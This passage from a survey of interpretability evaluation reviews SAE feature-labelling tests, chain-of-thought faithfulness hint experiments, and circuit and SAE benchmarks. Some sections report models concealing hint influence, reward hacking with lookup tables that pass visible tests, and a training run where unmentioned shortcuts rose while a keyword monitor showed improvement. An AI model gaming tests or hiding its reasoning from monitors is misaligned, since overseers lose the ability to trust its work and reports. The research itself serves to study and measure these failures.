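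Three papers examine the steering side of this gap. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) shows that one feature can have a stronger statistical link to an output than another, yet a smaller effect on it when someone intervenes. Ordinary prompts show how the output responds only to variation that occurs in them, so no correlation or classifier computed from them can determine what happens when an experimenter changes the feature's activity in other ways. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) adds that a feature's effect can change with the context, so a single steering score averages over possibly different effects. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that how closely other features' directions crowd around a feature partly predicts how hard one has to push it. The rank correlation reached 0.546 in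 magnitude on Gemma-2 models, but only 0.266 on a Llama model. How easily a feature can be steered therefore depends partly on the other features in the dictionary, which its label doesn't describe.

### What activates a feature and what the feature does

The difference between these two sides of a label already appeared in the first large collection of automatic labels. In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons (the individual units of a network) in GPT-2 XL. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 labels from the best-scoring 0.6 percent and tested them in two ways.

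The first test was whether each neuron was active on the text its label describes and inactive on other text. Only 64 percent of the phrases that fitted a label activated the neuron, and only 50 percent of the phrases that activated the neuron fitted its label. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but not on "Thursday".

The other test intervened on the neurons. The model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, giving them the values they have on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most such tasks, neurons chosen by their labels changed the answer about as often as neurons chosen at random. Choosing neurons whose activity tracked the relevant words worked much better. Huang and colleagues found no single neuron that could change the model's behaviour in this way, so some of the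 failure may come from using neurons as the unit rather than from the labels. This was one reason for the move to SAE features.

SAE features turned out to need both tests as well. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, defined one for each side:

- For the input test, a language model reads only the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the average activation is higher on the first five.
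- For the output test, the experimenters amplify the feature while the model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think", and do the same with two random features. A judge reads the label and picks the set of texts that matches it. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

They compared the usual labels, written from the texts that activate a feature most, with labels written from output evidence. This evidence was either the words whose scores the feature's direction raises or lowers most directly, or the words whose scores change most when someone amplifies the feature. The usual labels did better on the input test and the output-based labels did better on the output test, often by wide margins. For features in the main activity stream of Gemma-2-2B, the usual labels passed the output test 49 percent of the time, compared with 57 and 55 percent for the two kinds of output-based label.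 On the input test, the usual labels passed about 57 percent of the time, and adding either kind of output evidence raised this to 67 percent. Output evidence may help to predict inputs because many features promote words related to the ones that activate them.

One feature was active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition (its input label), and amplifying it produced text about war (its output label). Both labels are accurate, but together they suggest a more exact concept, war in social and business settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". The researchers compared the two labels for 100 features. For 41 features, the labels were similar; for 23, they described different aspects that together gave a fuller account; for 23, the output label was a more general version of the input label; and for 13, they had no clear relation. The sample included only labels that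 had passed the tests, so most of these differences are not simply errors by the labelling model.

Output evidence can also expose gaps in the input evidence. Some SAE features seem dead because no text in the reference dataset activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output evidence to write prompts for a sample of these features. The prompts activated 62 percent of the sampled features in the main activity stream, but only 9 percent of those in another kind of layer. A single word after the start-of-text marker was often enough.

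A newer comparison suggests that better labelling models will not close the gap by themselves. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, ran both tests on labels for three larger models, at two layers each. Some labels came from Neuronpedia, a public library of SAE features whose labelling models read activating text. The others came from models that read the feature's direction itself: Activation Oracles, an earlier method, and the team's own SAEExplainer. The averages over the six settings are:

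| Source of the labels | Passed input test (%) | Passed output test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Oracles | 49.7 | 60.2 |
| Neuronpedia, default labels by GPT-4o mini | 57.3 | 59.2 |
| Neuronpedia, labels by GPT-5 | 70.6 | 62.5 |
| SAEExplainer | 73.5 | 67.1 |

Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 raised the input score by 13 points but the output score by only 3. Using a model that reads activating text better mostly improves the account of what activates the feature. Activation Oracles did worse than the default labels on every input test but slightly better on average on the output tests. SAEExplainer's lead over GPT-5 was larger for output than for input, probably because a feature's direction is what the feature adds to the model's activity.

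Other researchers now write two-part labels from the start. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the weights to identify which tokens activate a feature and, separately, which tokens it promotes. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for transcoders and checks the input tokens by running them through the model. It has no comparable check for the output tokens, which it describes as potentially noisy and treats as optional. Natural language autoencoders test a label differently, by rebuilding the model's activity from the text, but this does not separate what activates a feature from what it promotes.

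### Tests that miss labels that are too broad

Even on the input side alone, a vague label can score as well as a good one on many popular metrics. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with an image-model neuron that activates only on pets. The test set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of activating pictures that fit the label, and precision is the share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that do both, divided by the number that do at least one.

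| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", because every picture that activates the neuron shows an animal. Checking a label only against the strongest activations measures recall, so even the label "thing" would get a perfect score. Precision favors labels that are too narrow, and gives perfect scores to "dog" and "cat".

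Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks and ran them on 18 metrics. Both checks alter a neuron's correct label. The missing-labels check randomly removes half the inputs that fit the label, which makes it too narrow, and the extra-labels check adds random inputs until twice as many fit, which makes it too broad. A usable metric should give the altered label a lower score almost every time. Only five metrics passed both checks: IoU, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall), correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. In the extra-labels check, recall did not fall for any neuron.

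The choice of test examples mattered as much as the formula. With inputs drawn evenly from the dataset, correlation gave the too-broad label a lower score for 99.9 percent of neurons. When half the examples came from the strongest activations and half were random, as in the GPT-4 labelling work, the share fell to 60 percent. Huang and colleagues had noticed earlier that random passages can miss a label's errors. If a neuron is active on "2000" but not "2001", and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001", the error shows up only in passages with "2001", and a small random sample will hardly ever include one.

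The 14-passage test in SAEBench has the same weakness. Say a text feature is active only on pets, its label is "animals", and one random passage in a hundred mentions an animal that isn't a pet. About 90 percent of the time, none of the ten random passages will mention such an animal, and a careful judge will then score 14 out of 14 with the wrong label. The interpretability scores in the study of 90 SAEs came from this test, so they may be high even for features with vague labels. That could weaken the link between the scores and steering, though nobody has measured by how much.

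Tests that start from the label tend to err in the other direction. If the label for the pet feature is "dogs", a language model will write five sentences about dogs, all of them will activate the feature, and the label will pass the input test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. "Animals" may pass as well, because one dog among the five sentences is enough to raise the average. SAEExplainer's training carries a similar risk because it rewards a label according to the strongest activation among texts written from it. This favours a narrow label that describes only what activates a broad feature most strongly. For one Gemma feature, the default label was about web development and programming syntax, and the sample text written from it produced no activation. SAEExplainer's label named the Dart programming language and particular files and classes, and its text activated the feature more strongly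 than anything in the reference data. The new label is clearly better, but the test can't show whether the feature also responds to other things.

Cost helps to explain why the weaker tests persist. People who judge labels usually see only the inputs that activate a neuron most, so their judgments again measure recall. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that measuring the correlation for one label over a whole image dataset, with three raters per image, would cost about $600. It reduced the cost of its full study from $108,000 to $720 by showing raters the most informative images and combining noisy ratings more carefully. Correlation can expose a label that is too broad or too narrow, but it tests only the label's account of what activates the neuron, so a label could score perfectly and still leave out what the neuron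 does to the output.

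## Measurements on written reasoning

A language model writes its own chain of thought, whereas someone else has to write the label for an SAE feature. If people could trust that text, they could supervise a model by reading it, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 shows that they can't assume it is accurate. Ablation is hard to use here because the written reasoning doesn't specify which parts of the network to switch off. Most researchers have instead planted a known influence in the prompt and checked whether the model mentions it.

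### The hint test

The experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with an added hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint presumably caused the switch, so the experimenter knows part of why the model gave that answer. The faithfulness rate is the share of these cases in which the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

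Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran this test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, ranging from 7 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The models answered 498 questions with five kinds of hint and switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, about a third of the 29,880 hinted runs that the design allows. Young then applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning:

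- A set of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found acknowledgements in 74.4 percent of cases.
- The same patterns, with a panel of three language models voting on the cases that the patterns missed, found them in 82.6 percent.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, found them in 69.7 percent.

The choice of classifier also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 with the patterns and panel (98.9 percent) but seventh with Sonnet (68.3 percent), while OLMo-3.1-32B went from ninth to third. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.67 (95 percent confidence interval 0.16 to 0.90). For DeepSeek-R1, the patterns and panel gave 94.8 percent and Sonnet gave 74.8 percent. Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) reported 39 percent in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, though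 with different prompts and another version of the model.

The disagreement depended heavily on the kind of hint:

| Hint | Switched cases | Patterns and panel (%) | Sonnet (%) | Same verdict (%) | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An authority suggests the answer (sycophancy) | 2,034 | 97.3 | 53.9 | 56.5 | 0.06 |
| The model supposedly gave this answer before (consistency) | 650 | 68.6 | 35.5 | 50.9 | 0.11 |
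| Data attached to the question contain the answer (metadata) | 1,531 | 60.4 | 69.9 | 70.7 | 0.36 |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access (unethical) | 3,232 | 88.4 | 79.4 | 82.3 | 0.35 |
| Grading code gives the answer away (grader) | 2,829 | 80.6 | 77.7 | 80.8 | 0.42 |

A kappa of 0.06 means that the two classifiers agreed on sycophancy hints barely more often than expected by chance. Their verdicts were still related, because the patterns and panel found an acknowledgement in all but two of the 1,097 cases where Sonnet found one, and in 883 others. Sonnet was applying a stricter standard to much the same evidence. Kappa is low because the patterns and panel found an acknowledgement in almost every case, so a high level of agreement was likely by chance.

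For grader hints, the classifiers' overall rates differ by only three points, but the classifiers disagreed on 19 percent of cases. Sonnet was stricter in 313 of those cases and more lenient in 230, so the disagreements mostly cancel out in the totals.

The 74.4 percent for the patterns alone is doubtful. Young's separate rates for the five kinds of hint average about 82 percent over the same cases, so either the overall figure or the separate rates must be wrong. This doesn't affect the comparison between Sonnet and the patterns combined with the panel.

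### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

Young attributes most of the disagreement to the difference between mentioning a hint and relying on it. In a typical example, the model notes that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry, and reports that it also arrives at B. The text patterns detect the mention, but Sonnet labels the hint unacknowledged, treating the professor's view as incidental to the argument. Young considers both readings defensible and concludes that the classifiers measure different things under the same name.

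Sonnet's standard is better for judging whether the reasoning is accurate. The case is in the dataset only because the model switched to B when the hint appeared, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false. The claim could still be true, because a model that is about equally likely to answer B or C might switch after any small change to the prompt. And Zaman and Srivastava (2025), whom Young cites, argue that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

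Some of the disagreement looks more like ordinary error. One model given a metadata hint wrote that D seemed most consistent with "the expected format", and Sonnet generously counted this as an implicit reference to the hint. The panel saw at most 4,000 characters of each piece of reasoning, so it could miss an acknowledgement that came later. Young had no human verdicts to compare with the classifiers' and can't say how much of the gap comes from such mistakes. Young recommends using at least two classifiers and publishing the range. That would be an improvement, provided nobody treats the range as a margin of error around one true rate.

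No classifier that reads only the text can determine whether the model relied on the hint. An experiment can get closer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, trained a small model on arithmetic problems with hints of the form "A Stanford professor guessed" followed by a number. They then changed the number in the prompt or in the reasoning, and measured how far each change moved the model's probabilities for its answer:

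(shift from editing the reasoning − shift from editing the prompt) / (sum of the two shifts)

The score is 1 if the answer follows only the reasoning and −1 if it follows only the prompt. Three-quarters of the hints in training were correct, so copying the hint was usually rewarded. Under ordinary training, the model followed wrong hints more and more often but seldom mentioned them, and the score became increasingly negative.

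### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity for reasoning

Jia and colleagues wanted metrics that don't need a new trick for each task. They write P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer. Information in the prompt can reach the answer through the reasoning, or it can bypass the reasoning altogether. Faithful reasoning has to meet three criteria:

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low. This is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once someone has read the reasoning.
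- Completeness: I(P; A | C) is about zero. This is how much the prompt would further reduce that uncertainty.
- Necessity: changing C changes A.

Suppose a prompt asks for 17 × 24, and the model writes out correct reasoning that reaches 408, then answers 408. An experimenter changes the total in the reasoning to 418, but the model still answers 408 because it had computed the product directly from the prompt. The written reasoning is sufficient and complete, but not necessary.

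Now suppose the prompt adds that a professor guessed 418. The model writes only that the product lies between 400 and 420, then answers 418. If the professor had guessed 412, the model would have written the same reasoning and answered 412. The reasoning is neither sufficient nor complete, because it never mentions the guess that determined the answer. It may still be necessary. If the experimenter changes the range in the reasoning to 300–320 and the model no longer answers 418, the model was using its reasoning to check the guess.

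Jia and colleagues call the three criteria logically independent, which isn't quite right. By definition,

I(P; A | C) = H(A | C) − H(A | P, C)

and the last term can't be negative, so the quantity for completeness is never larger than the one for sufficiency. Reasoning that fully determines the answer leaves nothing for the prompt to add. The reverse doesn't hold, because a model that writes "I'll guess" and picks an answer at random gives complete but insufficient reasoning. The first multiplication example also shows that completeness doesn't rule out a shortcut. The model took its answer straight from the prompt, and the reasoning happened to contain the same number.

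To measure sufficiency, Jia and colleagues have a separate reference model read the reasoning, and calculate its uncertainty about the answer. For the other two criteria they use the model's own probabilities p:

KL-DE = D( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) )

KL-Nec = D( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) )

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The experimenter gets p(A | C) by blocking attention from the answer tokens to the prompt tokens, and p(A | P) by blocking attention from the answer tokens to the reasoning tokens. A low KL-DE (DE for "direct effect") suggests completeness, and a high KL-Nec suggests necessity.

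A second pair of metrics uses gradients. Let g be the sensitivity of the model's loss on its answer to a tiny change in one token. Then:

Grad-DE = total g over the prompt / total g over all tokens

Grad-Nec = total g over the reasoning / total g over all tokens

Again, the first should be low and the second high.

### A necessity metric that pointed the wrong way

Jia and colleagues checked these metrics on two models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, using difficult science questions on which a hint had changed the model's answer. Four language models judged that the reasoning explicitly acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4 percent of cases for Qwen and 54.3 percent for DeepSeek. The sufficiency metric and both gradient metrics also scored Qwen higher. KL-Nec scored DeepSeek significantly higher, because blocking the reasoning changed Qwen's answers less. The team concluded that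 KL-Nec is biased and is unreliable on its own.

But KL-Nec may have measured necessity correctly. In these cases, the prompt already contains the hinted answer. If a model writes "the professor says B, so I'll go with B", the deciding information is in both the prompt and the reasoning, and blocking one leaves the other, as with "boring" and "tedious". A model could therefore openly acknowledge a hint and still have a low KL-Nec. The judges assessed acknowledgement, so their verdicts are a poor standard for a metric of necessity.

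The successes of the other metrics are also weaker evidence than they look. With only two models to rank, a metric that ranked them at random would be right half the time. Grad-DE and Grad-Nec are not independent, because they share a denominator, so a larger share for the reasoning usually means a smaller one for the prompt. Both add up sensitivities over tokens, which may favour a model that writes more.

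KL-DE has a different problem when the model is almost certain of its answer. The divergence is then approximately −log r, where r is the probability that the model gives the same answer with the prompt blocked. If r is 1 in 100, KL-DE is 4.6; if r is 1 in 10,000, it is 9.2. The score doubles, although in both cases the model would almost never give that answer from the reasoning alone. Training often makes models this certain. In a model trained to repair code, Jia and colleagues found that KL-DE depended strongly on the model's certainty but did not consistently rise or fall with it. Grad-DE varied much more smoothly, so they made the gradient metrics their main ones.

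Jia and colleagues still recommend the KL metrics when only the developer has the model's weights, because a reference model can stand in for the original. This substitution is risky for measuring necessity. If the reference model can solve the problem from the prompt, its output will barely change when the experimenter removes the reasoning, even if the original model depended on it. The gradient metrics are also limited because they measure responses only to tiny changes. Jia and colleagues describe all their metrics as diagnostics, not definitive causal tests.

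### Faithful reasoning and reasoning that a monitor can use

Many developers want readable reasoning so that a monitor, human or model, can catch misbehaviour. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, Meek, Sprejer and colleagues (2025) distinguish this property, monitorability, from faithfulness. Young, citing them, notes that the two properties can diverge when an outside model evaluates the reasoning.

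Jia and colleagues rewarded models for repairing programs, with some of the tests visible in the prompt. The models learned to cheat by writing a lookup table that returned the expected result for each visible test. These models passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32 percent of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the lookup table almost never appeared in the models' written reasoning. It appeared much more often after several modified forms of training that weakened the direct route from prompt to answer.

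In one of the published examples, the reasoning contains a description of real bugs in the program, a promise of a corrected version, and then a lookup table for all eight visible tests. The promise misrepresents what the model is doing, but a monitor that can read code would still catch the cheat at once. Similarly, in the professor example, a mention that misrepresents the professor's influence still shows a monitor where to look. Accurate reasoning can also be hard to monitor, for instance if the one incriminating step is in the middle of a hundred pages of algebra.

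A model can become easier to monitor without behaving better. The modified training exposed the lookup tables but did not eliminate them. In a further experiment on mathematics problems without hints, one modified method let only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the update. The resulting model was still swayed by wrong hints about as often as the ordinary one, but its reasoning showed signs of the hint in about 90 percent of those cases.

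### The Google training run

Training can damage monitorability if it puts direct pressure on the written reasoning. To estimate the size of this effect, Google analysed a small existing training run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reproduces the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

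These figures give very different impressions of how much openness the model lost. Suppose it took 100 shortcuts at the start of training and 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would rise from about 11 to 46, while acknowledged ones would fall only from about 89 to 80. These estimates are rough because the 26 percent increase is in signs of shortcuts, not confirmed ones. Most shortcuts were still visible to a careful reader at the end of training. But a monitor that counted suspicious words would have recorded a 61 percent improvement while the model's behaviour got worse.

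Google also examined a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate throughout. This supports the explanation that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline, but the comparison covers only two runs and doesn't show how large the effect would be in a bigger model.

### Reasoning without planted hints

Google could identify unmentioned shortcuts without planting anything, because the shortcuts left signs in the solutions. That works only for misbehaviour people already know how to recognise. Planted hints are similarly limited, because they show only whether a model acknowledges one conspicuous influence that the experimenter chose and can remove. A stereotype learned in training can't be deleted from the prompt. A model might also admit every time that it followed the professor's hint and still give a false account of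 how it does arithmetic.

The hint test also leaves out every case where the answer stayed the same, about two-thirds of the possible runs in Young's study. A hint may still have made the model more confident in some of those cases. Different hints also sway different models, so each model's faithfulness rate covers a different set of cases. A model swayed mostly by hints from professors may score differently from one swayed mostly by leaked grading code, even if both would treat any given hint the same way.

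Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, propose a test that needs no planted hint. They extend sufficiency from feature attributions to explanations of any kind, and prove that an explanation can be sufficient for one set of inputs but not for another. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and explains that the applicant's income is below $30,000. If it rejects every applicant tested with an income that low, the explanation is sufficient. If the test also includes retired people with low incomes and large savings, and the model approves them, the same explanation is no longer sufficient.

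Someone therefore has to specify the inputs. Nguyen and colleagues have the language model do this by generating alternative inputs that fit its explanation. Their metric, SCSuff, then scores whether the explanation contains enough information to account for the output across those inputs. It agreed with targeted tests where such tests were possible. By this measure, the explanations were generally insufficient, and larger or more accurate models did not do much better. The model's internal activity at the final token predicted the highest and lowest scores, so it might eventually help to flag bad explanations.

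However, SCSuff misses cases that the model doesn't consider. If the model never considers a retired applicant with large savings, its explanation can score well and still fail for such an applicant. Sufficiency also doesn't establish whether the model used the reasoning, as the answer of 408 showed.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* uses a different design, without hints, to test whether a model's stated reason fits the pattern of its choices. Its 2026 benchmark starts from 500 choices between two profiles, each with four attributes, and presents every choice in five themes and four versions of the prompt. With only four attributes, an experimenter can vary each one and see which of them matter. There is no such short list of possible reasons when a model decides how to repair a large program, so an experimenter would have to start by guessing what to vary.

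## Tests on models whose workings are known

If two metrics rank a pair of explanations differently, a third metric can't establish which ranking is right, because metrics that agree may share a flaw. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) acknowledges that there is no gold standard without ground truth for a model's reasoning. If researchers already know how a model works, they can check which metric scores the better explanation higher.

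Knowing how a model works helps when two metrics are supposed to measure the same thing, or when a metric gives the better score to an explanation that is plainly wrong. Even complete knowledge doesn't settle disagreements between metrics that test different claims, as with the review "dreadful, not good".

Researchers obtain ground truth in three main ways. The first is to build a network that runs a known program. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer (the type of network behind most language models), and InterpBench is a collection of small, partly synthetic transformers, each with a specified circuit. The second is to generate artificial activity, without a network, from a list of features the researchers chose. The third is to edit one fact in an ordinary trained model, so that researchers know at least one reason for its answer.

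### Choosing between circuits of the same size

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether a faithfulness score picks the better of two circuits. They compared only circuits of equal size, because a smaller circuit might do worse simply for having fewer parts. For each circuit S they calculated:

F(S) = −(average KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's)

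Q(S) = share of new prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the model

F is the faithfulness score under test. The experimenter can compute it by replacing the signals outside the circuit with values from another prompt, averages or zeros. Q is the reference score, and it always uses values from other prompts. Higher is better for both. F misranks a pair of circuits if one has the higher Q and the other has the higher F.

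The team used ten InterpBench models and four tasks for which people had worked out circuits by hand, three of them in GPT-2 small. One is the indirect-object task. In another, Greater-Than, the model completes a range of years and has to choose an end year later than the start year. (For this task, Q is the share of valid completions.)

In their first experiment, they altered known circuits rather than searching for new ones. They removed some of each circuit's parts and added the same number from outside, changing anything from a single part to 75 percent of the circuit. When they replaced signals with values from other prompts, F misranked 4.4 to 7.8 percent of pairs of altered circuits on the hand-analysed tasks, and 0.7 to 16.3 percent on InterpBench. On Greater-Than, using zeros instead raised the rate from 4.4 to 53.4 percent, slightly worse than chance. In those misranked pairs, the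 circuit with the better score was on average 25.5 percentage points less accurate. Zeros weren't always the worst choice. When the team compared the published indirect-object circuit with altered versions of it, using averages misranked 33.9 percent of pairs, while using zeros misranked only 3.9 percent.

They then compared circuits that four automatic discovery methods had produced. EAP and EAP-IG estimate the importance of each connection from gradients, ACDC removes connections one at a time, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. These are the results with values from other prompts:

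| Discovery method | Misranked, hand-analysed tasks (%) | Average loss in Q (points) | Misranked, InterpBench (%) | Average loss in Q (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 1.82 | 7.2 | 0.32 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 1.10 | 2.5 | 0.11 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 0.87 | 8.4 | 0.34 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 | 1.96 | 16.2 | 0.12 |

A score unrelated to Q would misrank about half of all pairs, so F is still a fair guide to Q. The losses are also mostly small. Q is measured on 100 prompts, each with three sets of replacement values, so one answer is worth a third of a point on a task with one answer per prompt. Some of these reversals are therefore probably noise. In the first experiment, at least a quarter of the reversals on the hand-analysed tasks involved a difference of a third of a point or less. However, 333 of the 2,879 involved a loss of at least 5 points.

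Geng and colleagues also tried two other metrics, based on differences in logits and in probabilities. Across the three kinds of replacement, the worse circuit scored better on all three metrics in 8.5 percent of comparisons between discovered circuits on the hand-analysed tasks. An analyst who trusted a circuit because it scored better on several metrics would have been wrong in those cases.

### Signals that the circuit needs

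Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to what they call context distortion. Ablation changes the signals that a circuit's parts normally receive from the rest of the network. A circuit that happens to tolerate the changed signals may then score higher than one that better reproduces what the model normally does.

Two tests of the same neurons disagreed in a small experiment on a trained model. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. Their activity was nearly the same whatever the country. They apparently supply a steady signal that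 later parts of the model rely on, and there was no evidence that they carry information about any particular capital.

To test their explanation, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs in which the error appeared on two separate sets of prompts and lowered Q by at least half a point. They left both circuits unchanged and restored some of the connections outside them to their values in the intact model. For 96 of the 100 pairs, they found a set of connections that, when restored, made the better circuit rank higher on F for both sets of prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5 percent of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

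The 96 percent figure is easier to reach than it sounds, because the search tried up to 50 random sets per case and needed only one to work. The cases were also selected, so the result doesn't show that context distortion causes 96 percent of all misrankings. Restoration isn't a better way to score circuits, either. The team acknowledges that the restored signals may contain information the circuit could not compute, and a circuit shouldn't get credit for that information.

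### Whether the yardstick is just another metric

Q is itself an ablation metric. It measures whether a circuit is sufficient by replacing the rest of the model and checking whether the answers match. A sceptic could therefore describe a misranking as another disagreement between two metrics, in which the researchers decided in advance which one was right.

Geng and colleagues reply that Q tracks damage to circuits that people already have reason to think are correct. The ten known InterpBench circuits score between 97.3 and 100 percent on Q, and the published indirect-object circuit scores 99 percent. As they replaced more of a known circuit, Q generally fell, reaching 48 percent for indirect-object circuits with three-quarters of their parts replaced. They accept that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing its mechanism, so they claim only to have shown that F mismeasures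 behaviour.

This reply is convincing for large differences in Q but much less so for small ones. It also works badly for one of the hand-analysed tasks, completing the documentation of Python functions. On that task the published circuit gives the model's answer only 34 percent of the time, and circuits from Edge-SP average 37 percent. Because Q uses values from other prompts, it favours versions of F that do the same. Miller and colleagues had found that the correct circuit can depend on the replacement, so part of the rise from 4.4 to 53.4 percent may reflect a change in what F measures.

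The InterpBench results are harder to dismiss because the researchers know the true circuit without consulting Q. On one InterpBench task, they made 30 circuits by replacing three-quarters of the true circuit's connections. With zeros as the replacement, all 30 scored better on faithfulness than the true circuit. On the yardstick, the altered circuits gave the model's answer 11 percent of the time on average, compared with 99.9 percent for the true circuit.

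KL divergence can produce such a result because it is higher for a confident error than for a uniform guess. Suppose there are ten possible answers and the model is almost certain of the right one. If setting the activations outside the true circuit to zero makes it malfunction and give the right answer a probability of only 0.001, its divergence is about 6.9. A circuit that gives every answer a probability of 0.1 has a divergence of about 2.3, so it scores better.

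### Three tests of SAE metrics

SAE metrics have a similar problem, since nobody knows the true list of features in a trained language model. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the metrics in SAEBench, checking how much each score varies across repeated measurements, how it changes as an SAE trains, and whether it tracks quality when the true features are known. Two disentanglement metrics, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP), did badly on all three checks.

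For the first test, Chanin ran each metric five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The most stable was a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five; its standard deviation was about 0.2 percent of its average. For automated interpretability the figure was 0.5 percent, for SCR it was 3 to 6 percent, and for TPP it reached 39 percent. From the standard deviation s of the five runs, he calculated how far apart two SAEs must score, with one run each, before the difference is significant at the 95 percent level:

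smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

For TPP at its usual setting, which ablates ten features, this is about 0.04. The SAE's average score was only 0.025.

The next test followed four SAEs through training on 1.5 billion tokens. With 500 features ablated, SCR and TPP scores fell during training. SCR also fell at its usual setting of ten features for two of the four SAEs. Chanin concludes that the metrics are faulty, because they imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. That conclusion assumes that training improves every quality of an SAE, which isn't guaranteed. Absorption shows that the training goal can damage some features, so an SAE might get better at reconstruction while its features become harder to separate. A falling score is a reason to suspect a metric, but it needs support from a test in which the right answer is known.

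Chanin also used these four SAEs to test how much the metrics agree. The SAEs differed in design and in the number of active features, and the average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44. For four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in only one setting, it was 0.08, so the rankings were almost unrelated. Developers usually have to choose between SAEs this similar. When Chanin retrained each Matryoshka SAE from three random starting points, the top-ranked SAE under many metrics changed each time. Only seven of 34 scores clearly distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

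The averages are more informative than individual disagreements. Chanin points to a correlation of −0.4 between two settings of the same sparse probing metric, but each setting ranks only four SAEs. Two random orderings of four items have a correlation of −0.4 or lower 9 times in 24.

### A dictionary with known features

For the last test, Chanin used SynthSAEBench-16k, which generates artificial activity from 16,384 known features, each with its own direction. Each sample is the sum of a few of these directions, each scaled by a random strength. Some features form hierarchies, in which a narrow feature such as "pig" can be active only if a broader one such as "mammal" is. He trained 35 SAEs of five designs on this activity. Each SAE had room for only 4,096 features, so it could be expected to learn roughly the most common quarter.

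Because he knew the true features, he could score each SAE's quality directly, and he did so in two ways. A direction score pairs the SAE's features with true features and measures how closely their directions match. An activity score measures whether each SAE feature is active exactly when the true feature is. The table shows the rank correlation of three SAEBench metrics with both scores:

| Metric | Features used or ablated | Correlation with direction score | Correlation with activity score |
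|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

SCR looks reasonable at its usual setting, but with 500 features it gives better SAEs lower scores. Chanin also made a perfect SAE, which contains exactly the 4,096 most common true features and outputs their exact activity. Even at the usual setting, SCR ranked this SAE below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

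The two truth scores also conflict. As an SAE uses more features at a time, the direction score stays high or rises, while the activity score usually falls because more features are active when they shouldn't be. Chanin counts a metric as successful if it tracks either score, which is a generous standard. Ground truth doesn't settle which score matters more, because that depends on the use. Steering a model requires the right directions, while using a feature as an alarm requires it to be active at the right times.

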